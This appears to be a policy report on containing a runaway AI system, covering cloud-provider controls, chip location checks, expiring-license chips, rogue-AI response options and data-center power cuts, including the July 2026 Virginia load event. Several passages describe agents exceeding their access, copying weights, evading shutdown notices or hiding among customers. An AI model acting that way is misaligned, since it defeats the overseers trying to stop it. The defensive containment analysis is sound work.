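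In that case the cloud provider has to search for the system. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), providers already collect names, payment details and login addresses, which a customer can fake. They also record which chips a customer rents and for how long, which a customer can hardly alter. Power use and traffic between machines give further clues about the work, though a customer willing to lose some performance could disguise them. Cloud services are generally designed so that providers can't inspect a customer's code or data.

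Classifiers using these clues have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), but nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to hide. A runaway agent also isn't usually training anything, and knowing that a customer is running inference doesn't distinguish that customer from others doing the same.

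Heim and colleagues rate it as highly feasible for a cloud provider to enforce rules against an account, but currently impossible to enforce them against a particular model without looking at customers' code or data. If officials asked a provider to stop every copy of one dangerous model, it could remove the model from any service it hosts itself, but it wouldn't know which customers were running private copies. It could compare stored files with a fingerprint of the model's weights, but an exact fingerprint no longer matches once someone has fine-tuned, compressed or encrypted the file.

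### What chip location adds

A cloud provider needs an inventory of its clusters to bill for them, so it should know which chips are in which rack and who is renting them. Governments mostly have no such list. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) finds no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centers, and a registry of large electricity users could help find the biggest sites.

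Trusted servers can also help locate a chip. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Measurements from several servers in different places narrow down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

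Barnett and colleagues' assessment of location tracking built into chips now looks out of date, at least for owners who cooperate. They put it in their lowest category of readiness, for technology without working prototypes. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud providers outside the United States to install software that checks where their chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data center chips and relies partly on signal timing.

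The Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at chip smuggling to China, would require some form of location check. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, though Nvidia's new requirement makes his account easier to believe. In July the bill was on course to join the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including a group of chip bills in the final package, according to Political Wire's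 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept periodic audits or company certifications as alternatives to timed signals. An audit can catch a smuggler, but in an emergency the latest one may be months old. Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, not what it is running.

### Where the search breaks down

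Resellers rent capacity from a large provider and rent it out again. The large provider's records list only the reseller, so if the reseller can't be reached, the provider must either wait or cut off all of the reseller's customers. Large providers could reduce this problem by requiring resellers to keep a contact on call and to give each customer a separate account.

Stopping an AI system is harder when it runs in a foreign region. An engineer in Seattle may be technically able to stop a machine in Frankfurt, but German customers and courts may object, and some European clouds are set up so that staff outside Europe can't operate them. As Ansari points out, a customer can also move work to a country with looser rules or split it among several providers. Splitting the work makes the customer look small and unremarkable to each provider.

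Searches based on size can't find small inference sites. A server with eight chips, enough to run a very large model, uses about 5,800 chip-hours a month, which costs roughly $17,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The $100 million of computing that would bring a model under the AI Kill Switch Act is nearly 6,000 times as much. A monitoring threshold designed to catch large training runs would be too high to detect the server. If the server is in a company's own office, no cloud provider has a record of it.

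### Which controls to use first

Providers have roughly seven ways to slow or stop a customer's system. The speeds below are rough estimates and apply to a provider with staff on call and the tools ready.

| Step | Speed | Who else it affects | Evidence lost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit request rates | Seconds to minutes | Few people if it covers one account; all users if it covers the model | None | The activity continues through other accounts |
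| Suspend accounts | Minutes | Everyone who relies on the customer's software | Little, unless suspension deletes temporary machines | Similar new accounts appear |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes, but hours for some temporary ones | Other programs that use the same keys | None | Logins continue, or unknown administrator accounts appear |
| Lower quotas or scheduling priority | Minutes for new jobs; running jobs may continue | Usually nobody | Unsaved work, if another job takes the chips | Chip use doesn't fall |
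| Isolate the network | Minutes | Users of the customer's services; every tenant if the whole building goes offline | Clues about whom the agent would have contacted next | Outgoing traffic continues |
| Stop jobs | Seconds, or minutes for an orderly stop | Users of those jobs | Whatever was in memory | The jobs restart, perhaps elsewhere |
| Power off machines | Minutes remotely; hours if someone has to go there | Everyone who shares the machines | Memory and any unsaved logs | Victims still see attacks |

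This order suits an alarm that may well be false. If an agent is breaking into other systems or trying to copy its own weights, the provider should instead isolate the network first. In July, cutting the agents' outbound access was far more effective than revoking their credentials.

A provider can also cap outgoing traffic, a milder form of isolation that is worth having in place all the time. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days under a cap of 10 megabits per second. The cap would barely affect a service that sends only text, since it allows well over 100,000 tokens a second. It would inconvenience customers who move video or large datasets, so it makes most sense on the servers that hold the weights.

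Several of these steps can seem to work when they haven't. Temporary credentials may stay valid for hours after someone deletes the key that created them. Lowering a customer's quota generally prevents them from starting new machines but leaves existing ones running. On some clouds, a new firewall rule blocks new connections without closing those already open. A stopped job may start again unless someone has turned off automatic restarts. Staff should check each step from outside the system, for example by looking at traffic on the provider's network equipment instead of relying on data from the suspect machine.

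Responders also need their own access to the affected computers. The July agents had administrator access to a research cluster, so they could in principle have undone changes that responders made through the cluster's own tools. A provider should keep emergency accounts on a separate system. Before doing anything the agent might notice, it should also copy logs to storage that the customer can't reach.

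### Orderly and sudden stops

A long training run regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model plus whatever else the program needs to resume training. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint might be 14 terabytes, which takes a little over two minutes to save at 100 gigabytes per second. In an orderly stop, the program finishes its current step, saves a checkpoint and exits. After a sudden stop, engineers must return to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since.

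Suddenly stopping a training run loses only the work done since its last save. If a run on 20,000 chips saves every half hour and each chip costs $3 an hour, the stop wastes at most $30,000 of computing. Leaving the cluster idle afterward costs about $1.4 million a day. Lost work is therefore a poor reason to give a dangerous training run extra time. However, a sudden stop can also damage files or equipment, and a large, abrupt fall in electricity demand can disrupt the power grid.

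Inference has much less to save than training, because answering questions doesn't change the weights. In an orderly stop, the service refuses new requests and finishes those already accepted, which takes seconds for a chatbot and possibly hours for an agent on a long task. A sudden stop interrupts work partway through. This is annoying for a chatbot's users, but an agent may have sent a payment without recording it, or moved only half of a hospital's database. If the system is trustworthy and the problem is a shortage of chips, it's usually worth waiting for the agent to reach a safe point.

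In a containment emergency, an orderly stop can backfire because cloud software often warns a job before ending it. Amazon, for example, gives customers two minutes' notice before it takes back discounted spare capacity. An agent with access to its own machine could read such a notice and use the time to delete logs or start another copy of itself. It is better for responders to cut the network without warning, copy the memory of the ordinary servers that direct the agent, and then stop everything abruptly. Copying memory from the AI chips is generally harder, and responders may have to skip it.

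Reinforcement learning combines both problems, since the model acts while its weights change. A final checkpoint is valuable evidence, and older ones may show when the bad behavior began, so someone needs to suspend the routine deletion of old files. But each checkpoint is another copy of a dangerous model, and in July OpenAI at first overlooked one.

### Where the toolkit came from

Most of these controls are ordinary cloud administration, but two papers describe how to use them for AI safety. Heim and colleagues gave compute providers four roles. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store the usage data that lets investigators trace an incident. As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether the work matches what the customer described. As enforcers, they limit or withdraw access to chips.

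The paper bases its proposal on banking, where the law already requires private companies to identify customers and report suspicious payments. It focuses mainly on companies that break rules about large training runs. Bank-style checks suit that purpose because a training run lasts for weeks, but an emergency leaves much less time. The record keeping and enforcement still work well in an emergency, and the paper suggests turning off one workload or reducing a customer's chips as milder alternatives to closing the account.

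*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a toolkit for developers with five kinds of restriction: on particular users, on how often people can use the model, on its capabilities or features, on what people may use it for, and a complete shutdown. The toolkit is part of a cycle borrowed from cybersecurity, in which a company prepares, monitors, acts, and then repairs the model and learns from the incident.

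In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises its limit on requests per hour, and people start using the model to run agents continuously. Some agents help destabilize a small country's government, while others steal chip designs. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It also helps other critical customers move to backup systems. Raising the limit again takes months because the company first has to identify the attackers.

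The approved list is the most useful part of this example because, without one, a developer in a hurry would have to choose between restricting an ambulance service and leaving a gap for the attackers. However, an agent that steals an approved customer's key escapes the limit. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control of access to their models and use their contracts to reserve the right to impose restrictions. They accept that their toolkit is largely useless for models whose weights are public.

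### What companies offer in 2026

Hosted models are easy to withdraw, as Anthropic's case in June showed. There is less evidence that a single agent running inside a company can be stopped. OpenAI has its 30-minute rule, and MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch blocks the credentials an agent needs to work. MuleSoft says the stop order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", Axios reports. That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but it wouldn't have covered those that one of OpenAI's agents found on the public internet.

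Outside testing is a better guide to how well a developer's monitoring works than the developer's promises. According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which now have fixes. It is encouraging that Anthropic allowed the test, but the results suggest that companies that haven't allowed one have similar weaknesses they don't know about.

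None of these products and policies commits a cloud provider to stopping a customer within a set time of a credible warning. Such a promise would help an outside victim more than another internal control would. Providers could reasonably limit it to warnings from approved security teams or officials, so that a competitor couldn't take a business offline by making a false report.

### Chips that need permission to run

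All these controls depend on a cooperative owner. An owner who wants to keep the chips running can block a shutdown message before it reaches them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore concludes that the only reliable remote off switch is a license that expires. The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, so blocking messages doesn't keep it running. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips of this kind in 2024.

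*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how an off-switch built into a chip might work. Thousands of small security circuits are spread across the chip, and each controls an essential function, such as passing data from one part to another. When the chip powers on, each circuit has an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs a license for that number with a secret key. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to its allowance, then uses up one unit with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the function stops working and the chip no longer computes correctly.

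Each license matches a new random number, so an owner can't reuse an old license. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 chip.

The design exists only on paper, though it looks inexpensive. Ansari says off switches inside chips need more research, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take four more years to become widespread. If work began today, they would be widespread sometime between 2032 and 2034. In the meantime, older chips would keep running without a license.

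A quicker version might use existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that manufacturers could add licenses through firmware, the basic software built into a chip, and that someone could deliver renewals to offline machines on a physical drive. Petrie warns that firmware is easier to defeat, because a skilled attacker may need to break only one protection. Ansari describes another variant, in which a chip without a valid license drops to 1% of its normal speed. That would ruin a training run, but an agent could still work slowly.

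Expiring licenses also work poorly in emergencies. Petrie suggests making them last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't disable legitimate users. But a runaway system could then keep running for days after officials refuse to renew its license. Hourly licenses would stop it sooner, but an outage of little more than an hour at the licensing authority could shut down every hospital and bank that depends on these chips. And because each license allows a set number of operations, not hours, it would last ten times as long on a chip running at a tenth of its full speed.

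The secret keys create a further risk. A thief could use them to unlock the chips, and destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends storing backups in several places and requiring several parties to agree before anyone can use the keys. These precautions are sensible, but each additional party slows an urgent decision.

Licensed chips would be more useful for keeping a stop in place than for starting one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a limited computing budget, which governments could decline to renew to pause AI development. This method is slow but reasonable for a pause. A provider's network controls already exist and are faster against an agent that can spread over a weekend.

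### When copies already run elsewhere

Suppose a dangerous agent has copied its model to rented servers at fifty providers. If responders have a 95% chance of stopping each copy, and the attempts are independent, they have only about an 8% chance of stopping them all. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, they would need a 99.8% chance of stopping each one. They would also have to act at nearly the same moment, because any surviving copy could detect that the others were disappearing and move.

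Barnett and colleagues write that finding such a system could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", especially if it runs on home computers or a network of hijacked machines. The largest models are still hard to run this way, because a terabyte of weights doesn't fit on a home computer and splitting a model among distant machines makes it slow. Smaller or compressed models don't have this problem. The paper suggests identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and websites for hiring freelancers, to make it harder for an agent to acquire new resources. Responders could also ask the public not to cooperate with the system. These measures could slow its spread while the search continued, but they wouldn't remove any copies.

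In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. Vermeer examines a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, and AI tools that would fight the rogue system, and finds none of them likely to be reliable.

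The internet has no central switch. The government could try to make the largest networks stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between them, but many of the companies that run these networks are outside the United States. It might have more success with the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the system's 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Even if all 13 servers went down, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

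Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. At best, a shutdown would contain the system without removing it, and people would have to coordinate the rest of the response without the internet.

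A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Covering the continental United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and nobody knows how much equipment they would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, so data centers might survive better than the power grid. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war. It is hard to imagine a situation where this would be the best choice.

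Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more promising, though highly speculative. One kind would copy itself across infected computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another would find and delete the rogue system. Defenders could run such a tool on whole data centers, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing capacity. But a tool powerful enough to defeat the rogue system might itself be hard to control, and restrictions meant to keep it safe could cause it to fail.

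The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, but its conclusions favor them. Planning with other countries and companies before a crisis would allow many coordinated local shutdowns, which would do less damage than one global action and probably work better. Vermeer suggests that responders could instead cut power to the buildings where the system is running, if they can identify them.

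## What happens when data centers are cut off from the grid

If responders know which buildings a dangerous AI system is running in, they can ask the electric utility to cut the power, as Vermeer suggests. The utility could probably do it within minutes of agreeing, but the computers would normally keep running, because companies design data centers to survive a power cut. On July 22, 2026, after a fault on one power line, data centers in Northern Virginia stopped drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) from the grid within two minutes and switched to backup power. The sudden fall in demand disturbed the grid far beyond Virginia.

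### From the substation to the chip

Electricity travels to a cluster of data centers at high voltage, often 230,000 volts (230 kV) in northern Virginia. Transformers at a substation and then beside each building lower the voltage in stages to a few hundred volts. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a cabinet of electronics with batteries attached, and on to the racks of computers. Circuits next to each chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

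The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) constantly measures the incoming voltage. When the voltage drops too low, a UPS typically takes three milliseconds to stop drawing grid power, according to Schneider Electric, which makes these systems. The figure appears in the presentations at the *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid. Diesel generators usually start and take over in under a minute, before the batteries run out.

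NERC's *Incident Review* describes three common designs for an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Some data centers have central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and others have thousands of small ones, each supplying 3 or 4 kilowatts inside a rack. Both types run on batteries and normally switch back to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers. The third design uses a heavy flywheel, whose momentum keeps a generator turning until a clutch connects a diesel engine. Someone usually has to switch this type back to the grid by hand.

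Cooling needs backup power too, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. If the coolant pumps stopped, the chips would overheat and switch off within minutes. But anyone able to stop the pumps could probably switch off the computers directly, with less risk of damage. The network equipment also has backup batteries and generators, so a dangerous agent would still have its chips and internet connection after a power cut, even though the utility's meter would read zero.

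An emergency power-off button works better because it cuts the electricity between the UPS and the computers, where batteries and generators can't replace it. Its main purpose is to protect firefighters and staff from electric shock. One button normally cuts power to one room, including its cooling. Everything in the room stops at once, and the computers lose whatever was in memory. The button is probably the surest way to stop machines that no longer respond to commands, but someone has to be in the building to press it.

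Many newer data centers don't have emergency power-off buttons, because people have pressed them by accident and US electrical rules let designers leave them out. Staff there would have to keep the generators from starting and then open the breakers between the UPS and the racks. An emergency plan should list those breakers for each room, since an operator who has never done this could easily open the wrong ones.

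### How long the diesel lasts

A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns a little over a third of that into electricity, so it burns about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. A site that draws 100 MW, including cooling, would burn about 7,000 gallons an hour.

If the site has 50 generators of 2.5 MW, which leaves some spare capacity, and each has a 5,000-gallon tank, the 250,000 gallons of fuel would last about 36 hours. Operators commonly plan for 24 to 48 hours, and the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12. A tanker truck carries roughly 7,500 gallons, so about one delivery an hour would keep the site running indefinitely.

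An operator who wanted to keep running could stretch 36 hours of fuel to 15 days by switching off nine-tenths of the machines, provided staff could share fuel between tanks. The remaining 10 MW could still power hundreds of servers, each of which could run a very large model on its own.

The cost of diesel wouldn't put much pressure on the operator either. A day's fuel costs about $670,000 at $4 a gallon. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site has 50,000 chips. At $3 an hour each, they earn $3.6 million a day.

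Officials who order a power cut also need to stop fuel deliveries or send someone to shut down the generators. Otherwise the generators would keep the data center running for most of a weekend, and an agent that can spread through a company's systems over a weekend would have most of the time it needs.

### Sites with their own power plants

Some AI data centers generate their own electricity all the time. For example, Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, mentions gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. A pipeline delivers gas continuously, so the turbines don't depend on fuel stored in a tank. The utility can't disconnect such a site if it has no grid connection, and even a connected site may be able to keep running after it is cut off.

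Officials would then have to go to the gas supplier, which the last step of the ladder by Colgan and colleagues doesn't include. The supplier's pipeline may also carry gas for heating homes. Officials could instead stop the turbines on site, but that again requires the operator's cooperation or a way into the building.

Contracts lead designers to make the power harder to interrupt. According to Malik, Microsoft requires a planned 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas to have 99.999% reliability, or at most about five minutes of interruption a year. Engineers usually meet such a target by duplicating equipment so that no single failure stops the supply, which means that no single switch is likely to stop it either.

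### What happened on July 22, 2026

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) is the best public account of the Virginia event and combines preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion Energy, the local utility. At 7:56 a.m. a wire pulled loose from its fitting on a 230 kV line. Dominion thinks badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. The short circuit carried 28,800 amperes, and protective equipment disconnected the line within 50 milliseconds, as it should have.

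The equipment then reconnected the line several times to check whether the fault had gone. This is standard practice because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, are temporary. This one was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit and voltage dip. Dominion's timeline implies six faults in 81 seconds.

By 7:56:33, data centers had disconnected 2,970 MW of load from the grid. This loss of load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to switch to backup power at 7:57:40. Some capacitor banks, which raise voltage, disconnected automatically. Operators also put two reactors, which lower voltage, into service within four minutes of the first fault.

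Meanwhile PJM had far more electricity than its customers were using. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, rose to 60.092 hertz. Some of the surplus flowed into neighboring grids, raising PJM's exports from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds. PJM told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the standard allows 30 minutes. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

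The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, but total demand fell by only 3,869 MW in Dominion's area and 3,779 MW across PJM. Neither company has explained the gap. The larger figure counts the data centers that disconnected, while the smaller ones compare all customers' demand before and after. Battery systems often reconnect to the grid, so some of the first data centers may have returned before the second group disconnected. Other customers were probably using more power, because demand tends to rise on a summer morning and some appliances draw more when the voltage is high.

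The measurements also differ in timing, as PJM recorded its lowest demand at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second loss in Dominion's timeline. About 3,800 MW is therefore a reasonable estimate of the sudden drop in demand on the grid, while 4,069 MW is a better estimate of how much data center demand moved to backup power at some point.

Nobody has published a count of the computers that stayed on, because PJM and Dominion measured electricity, not computing. But both describe the event as a transfer to backup power. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at AWS, writes in the POWER commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a facility making this transfer "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". If most of the affected computers in the world's largest cluster of data centers had stopped, customers would have noticed. If a utility had deliberately cut power to the same buildings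 for half an hour, very little computing would have stopped.

One data center also sent current back into the broken line during three of the attempts to reconnect it, though the findings don't show how. Repair crews and emergency responders therefore can't assume a line is safe to touch just because the utility has disconnected its end.

### The smaller events of 2024 and 2025

About 1,500 MW of data center demand dropped off the grid on July 10, 2024, and a similar amount dropped off the same part of the grid on February 17, 2025. NERC investigated the 2024 event in detail. A lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line, and attempts to reconnect the line produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

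Most of the data centers stayed connected through the first two dips. At the third, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at once and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC traced this to a setting that counts disturbances. Typically, if the UPS detects three within a minute, the data center switches to its backup system and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand. The setting makes sense for one building, because three dips in a minute suggest a problem on the grid, but when many buildings use the same setting, they all disconnect together.

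The utility did not disconnect any of the demand lost in 2024. The frequency reached 60.047 Hz, and the voltage rose to 7% above normal. Dominion's operators removed nine capacitor banks in seven minutes to lower the voltage. In July 2026, the grid lost about two and a half times as much demand, and the frequency rose about twice as far.

In July 2026, the first big loss of load came just after the fourth fault, which would also fit a fault-counting scheme. PJM has said only that the cause was probably the data centers' ride-through performance. The load returned quickly, which suggests that at least some of the equipment behaved differently than in 2024.

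Dominion told the NERC conference in February 2026 that it had seen several transfers of 500 to 1,700 MW since July 2024. After the first two, the demand took more than three hours to return. After later ones, most of it returned within one to 15 minutes. Some data centers did not transfer at all, however close they were to the fault, and sites owned by the same company sometimes reacted differently to similar voltage dips. This is fairly good evidence that equipment settings and design matter more than the severity of the fault, and settings are often cheap to change.

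### Why frequency and voltage rise

Generators in power plants across eastern North America spin in step, and the grid's frequency reflects their speed. Turbines turn the generators, while customers' demand for electricity slows them down. When a lot of demand disappears, the turbines keep pushing just as hard for a moment, so the generators speed up.

The energy in a spinning machine is proportional to the square of its speed, so a small percentage increase in energy raises the speed by half that percentage. Suppose all the spinning machines on a grid hold 2 million megajoules. In one second, a surplus of 4,000 MW would add 4,000 megajoules, or 0.2%. That would raise the machines' speed by 0.1% and the grid's frequency from 60 Hz to 60.06 Hz.

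Automatic controls then start reducing the turbines' power, which helps explain why the frequency in July peaked at 60.092 Hz. If the frequency rises much too far, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, and if too many disconnect, the surplus becomes a shortage. The frequency in July wasn't close to that level. The same loss of demand would be more dangerous on a smaller, separate grid such as the one in Texas, because frequency rises faster on a grid with less spinning energy. With a tenth of the spinning energy, it would rise ten times as fast.

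High voltage is a more local problem. Voltage drops as electricity passes through long lines and transformers, and it drops more when demand is heavy. Utilities compensate with capacitors near their customers. For example, electricity might leave a power plant at 104% of its normal voltage, lose 8 points on the way and regain 5 from capacitors, so customers receive 101%. If most of the demand disappears, the loss might shrink to 1 point while the capacitors still add 5, so the remaining customers receive 108%.

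In July, the high voltage did more immediate damage than the high frequency, because it caused the second loss. Officials could cause the same problem by shutting down half the data centers in a district at once, because the rise in voltage might push the other half onto backup power.

In August, PJM reported that the grid hadn't suffered significant reliability impacts. In November, when it was asking for new rules, PJM (2026) wrote that such transfers "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". The later wording helps PJM's case for new rules, but both descriptions can fit a near miss. Utility Dive calculated that the loss was about 3.8% of PJM's demand. It happened on a summer morning, when many power plants were running and had room to cut back. On a mild spring night with demand of 65,000 MW, the same loss would be nearly 6%, and Savalia points out that plants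 already at minimum output can't cut back further.

The potential loss of demand is also growing. PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30 more by 2030. If the same share of 40 gigawatts disconnected at once, the grid would lose about 15 gigawatts of demand. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but NERC notes that they haven't traditionally prepared for a sudden loss of demand on this scale.

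Stopping one ordinary data center affects the grid too little to be a reason for hesitation. A 100 MW site was about 0.1% of PJM's demand that morning. The effect on the grid becomes a serious concern when officials want to stop a gigawatt campus or a whole district of data centers.

### A sudden stop and a gradual one

The table compares two ways of removing 4,000 MW. The figures are illustrative and assume that power plants can lower their output by 400 MW a minute.

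| | All within two minutes | 200 MW a minute for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Demand removed after two minutes | 4,000 MW | 400 MW |
| Surplus after two minutes | 3,200 MW | Close to zero |
| Time until supply matches demand again | About 10 minutes | They match throughout |
| Control of voltage | Operators react after it rises | Operators can remove capacitors as demand falls |
| Extra time for the last AI system to stop | Up to 2 minutes | Up to 20 minutes |

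The gradual stop is much easier on the grid, but 20 minutes is a long time to leave a dangerous agent running. Responders can reduce that risk by stopping the most suspicious cluster first. If the 4,000 MW consists of forty 100 MW sites, they could stop one every 30 seconds.

If copies of the agent are running at several sites, however, stopping them one by one could warn the rest. Responders could isolate every site from the network simultaneously and then shut down the machines gradually. A training run can continue for a while without the internet, so its power use might hardly change. An inference service would soon run out of requests and its chips would go idle, so the grid operator would need a warning before the isolation as well as before the shutdown.

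Stopping a job through software can shock the grid as much as opening a breaker, since a chip with no work uses much less power. AI training already causes large swings in demand because the chips work in unison, then pause together to exchange results. Malik quotes one equipment executive who says half the demand of a gigawatt data center can appear and disappear every few seconds, and another who says a site may briefly draw 50% more than its design capacity. Both sell equipment for managing power, so they have an interest in making the problem sound serious, but almost all of the more than three dozen power experts Malik heard from said the physical stresses were evident.

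The swings in power demand have cracked turbines and worn out some batteries within months or even weeks. Backup power at an AI site is therefore slightly less certain to work as designed, but nobody should rely on its failure to stop an agent.

Some operators smooth swings in power demand by having chips run pointless calculations when they would otherwise be idle. In principle, responders could do the same in an emergency. They would stop the dangerous job at once, start a harmless calculation on the same chips, and reduce it over 20 minutes so that demand on the grid falls gradually. There is no well-known test of this in a containment emergency, and it requires full control of the machines. Without that control, responders might be able to use load banks, the large electric heaters that technicians use to test generators.

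### What to tell the grid operator

Before a large shutdown, the grid operator needs to know which substations will lose demand, how many megawatts each will lose, when the shutdown will start and how fast it will go. It also needs to know whether the computers are really stopping or only moving to backup power, because a site on backup may return by itself, and a sudden return causes the opposite problem. (An order to run backup generators during a power shortage has the same effect on the grid as a disconnection, so it needs the same care.)

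Cloud companies should also tell the grid operator where their software will send the displaced work. If Virginia's data centers stop and their workloads restart in Ohio, electricity demand in Ohio will jump, possibly on power lines with little spare capacity. The grid operator also needs the phone number of someone who can pause the shutdown if the voltage gets too high.

Even five minutes' notice would help grid operators, who could disconnect capacitors early, delay power plants that were about to start, and warn neighboring grids. The notice should go through a channel that the AI system can't read, so that it doesn't alert the system too.

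The operator should already have the technical details on file. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert asking grid planners to collect data centers' UPS settings, the voltage and timing at which they reconnect, and how fast their demand can rise and fall, as Savalia describes. NERC intended the alert to cover the period before binding standards exist (NERC, 2026). In a September 2025 report covering more than 33 gigawatts of operating data centers, NERC had found that about three-quarters of the computer models of their demand couldn't properly represent how they behave, according to Malik.

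### Rules for staying connected

Six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate power grid, issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). The July 16 order requires NERC to file its first standards for large computing sites by December 31, 2026, along with rules for registering the companies responsible. NERC must also file a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

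The first standards, which NERC (2026) released as drafts for comment in August, cover connection studies, data for computer models, operational communications and the recording of disturbances. They won't yet set minimum requirements for ride-through; PJM expects those in 2027. The drafts moved closer to adoption in October and would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

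On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through standard rather than wait for the national one. PJM's standard would take effect on January 16, 2027, and give existing data centers a year to comply. The following limits come from PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), written in September, so the final version may differ.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long a data center must stay connected |
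|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

Under the draft, a data center could draw less power during a deep voltage dip, but would have to return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The draft would also ban disconnecting from the grid based only on the number of dips. If a site's equipment can't work without counting dips, the site would have to stay connected through at least six in 90 seconds.

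These limits would have covered the 2024 event, when six dips came within 82 seconds and the longest lasted 0.066 seconds. PJM says they would also have reduced the effects in July 2026. That seems right for the first loss, assuming the dips were similar, but it is less clear for the second, because a data center could still disconnect after one second if the voltage stayed above 110%.

Some owners can comply cheaply by updating their software. Schneider's older systems wait for one second of stable voltage and then, by default, take another ten seconds to return to the grid. An update cuts the return to 0.3 seconds after a short dip. Savalia warns that other sites would need design changes that take years, which would make PJM's one-year deadline difficult to meet.

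Texas's ride-through rules, which took effect on August 1, 2026, instead exempt data centers that were already operating or had approval to connect by November 14, 2025, and some others with signed agreements, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026). The exemption is fairer to companies that built under the old rules, but it leaves the most sensitive existing equipment in place. A NERC draft recommends the Texas rules as a starting point for national ones, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. However, PJM's approach would do more about the data centers that caused the Virginia events.

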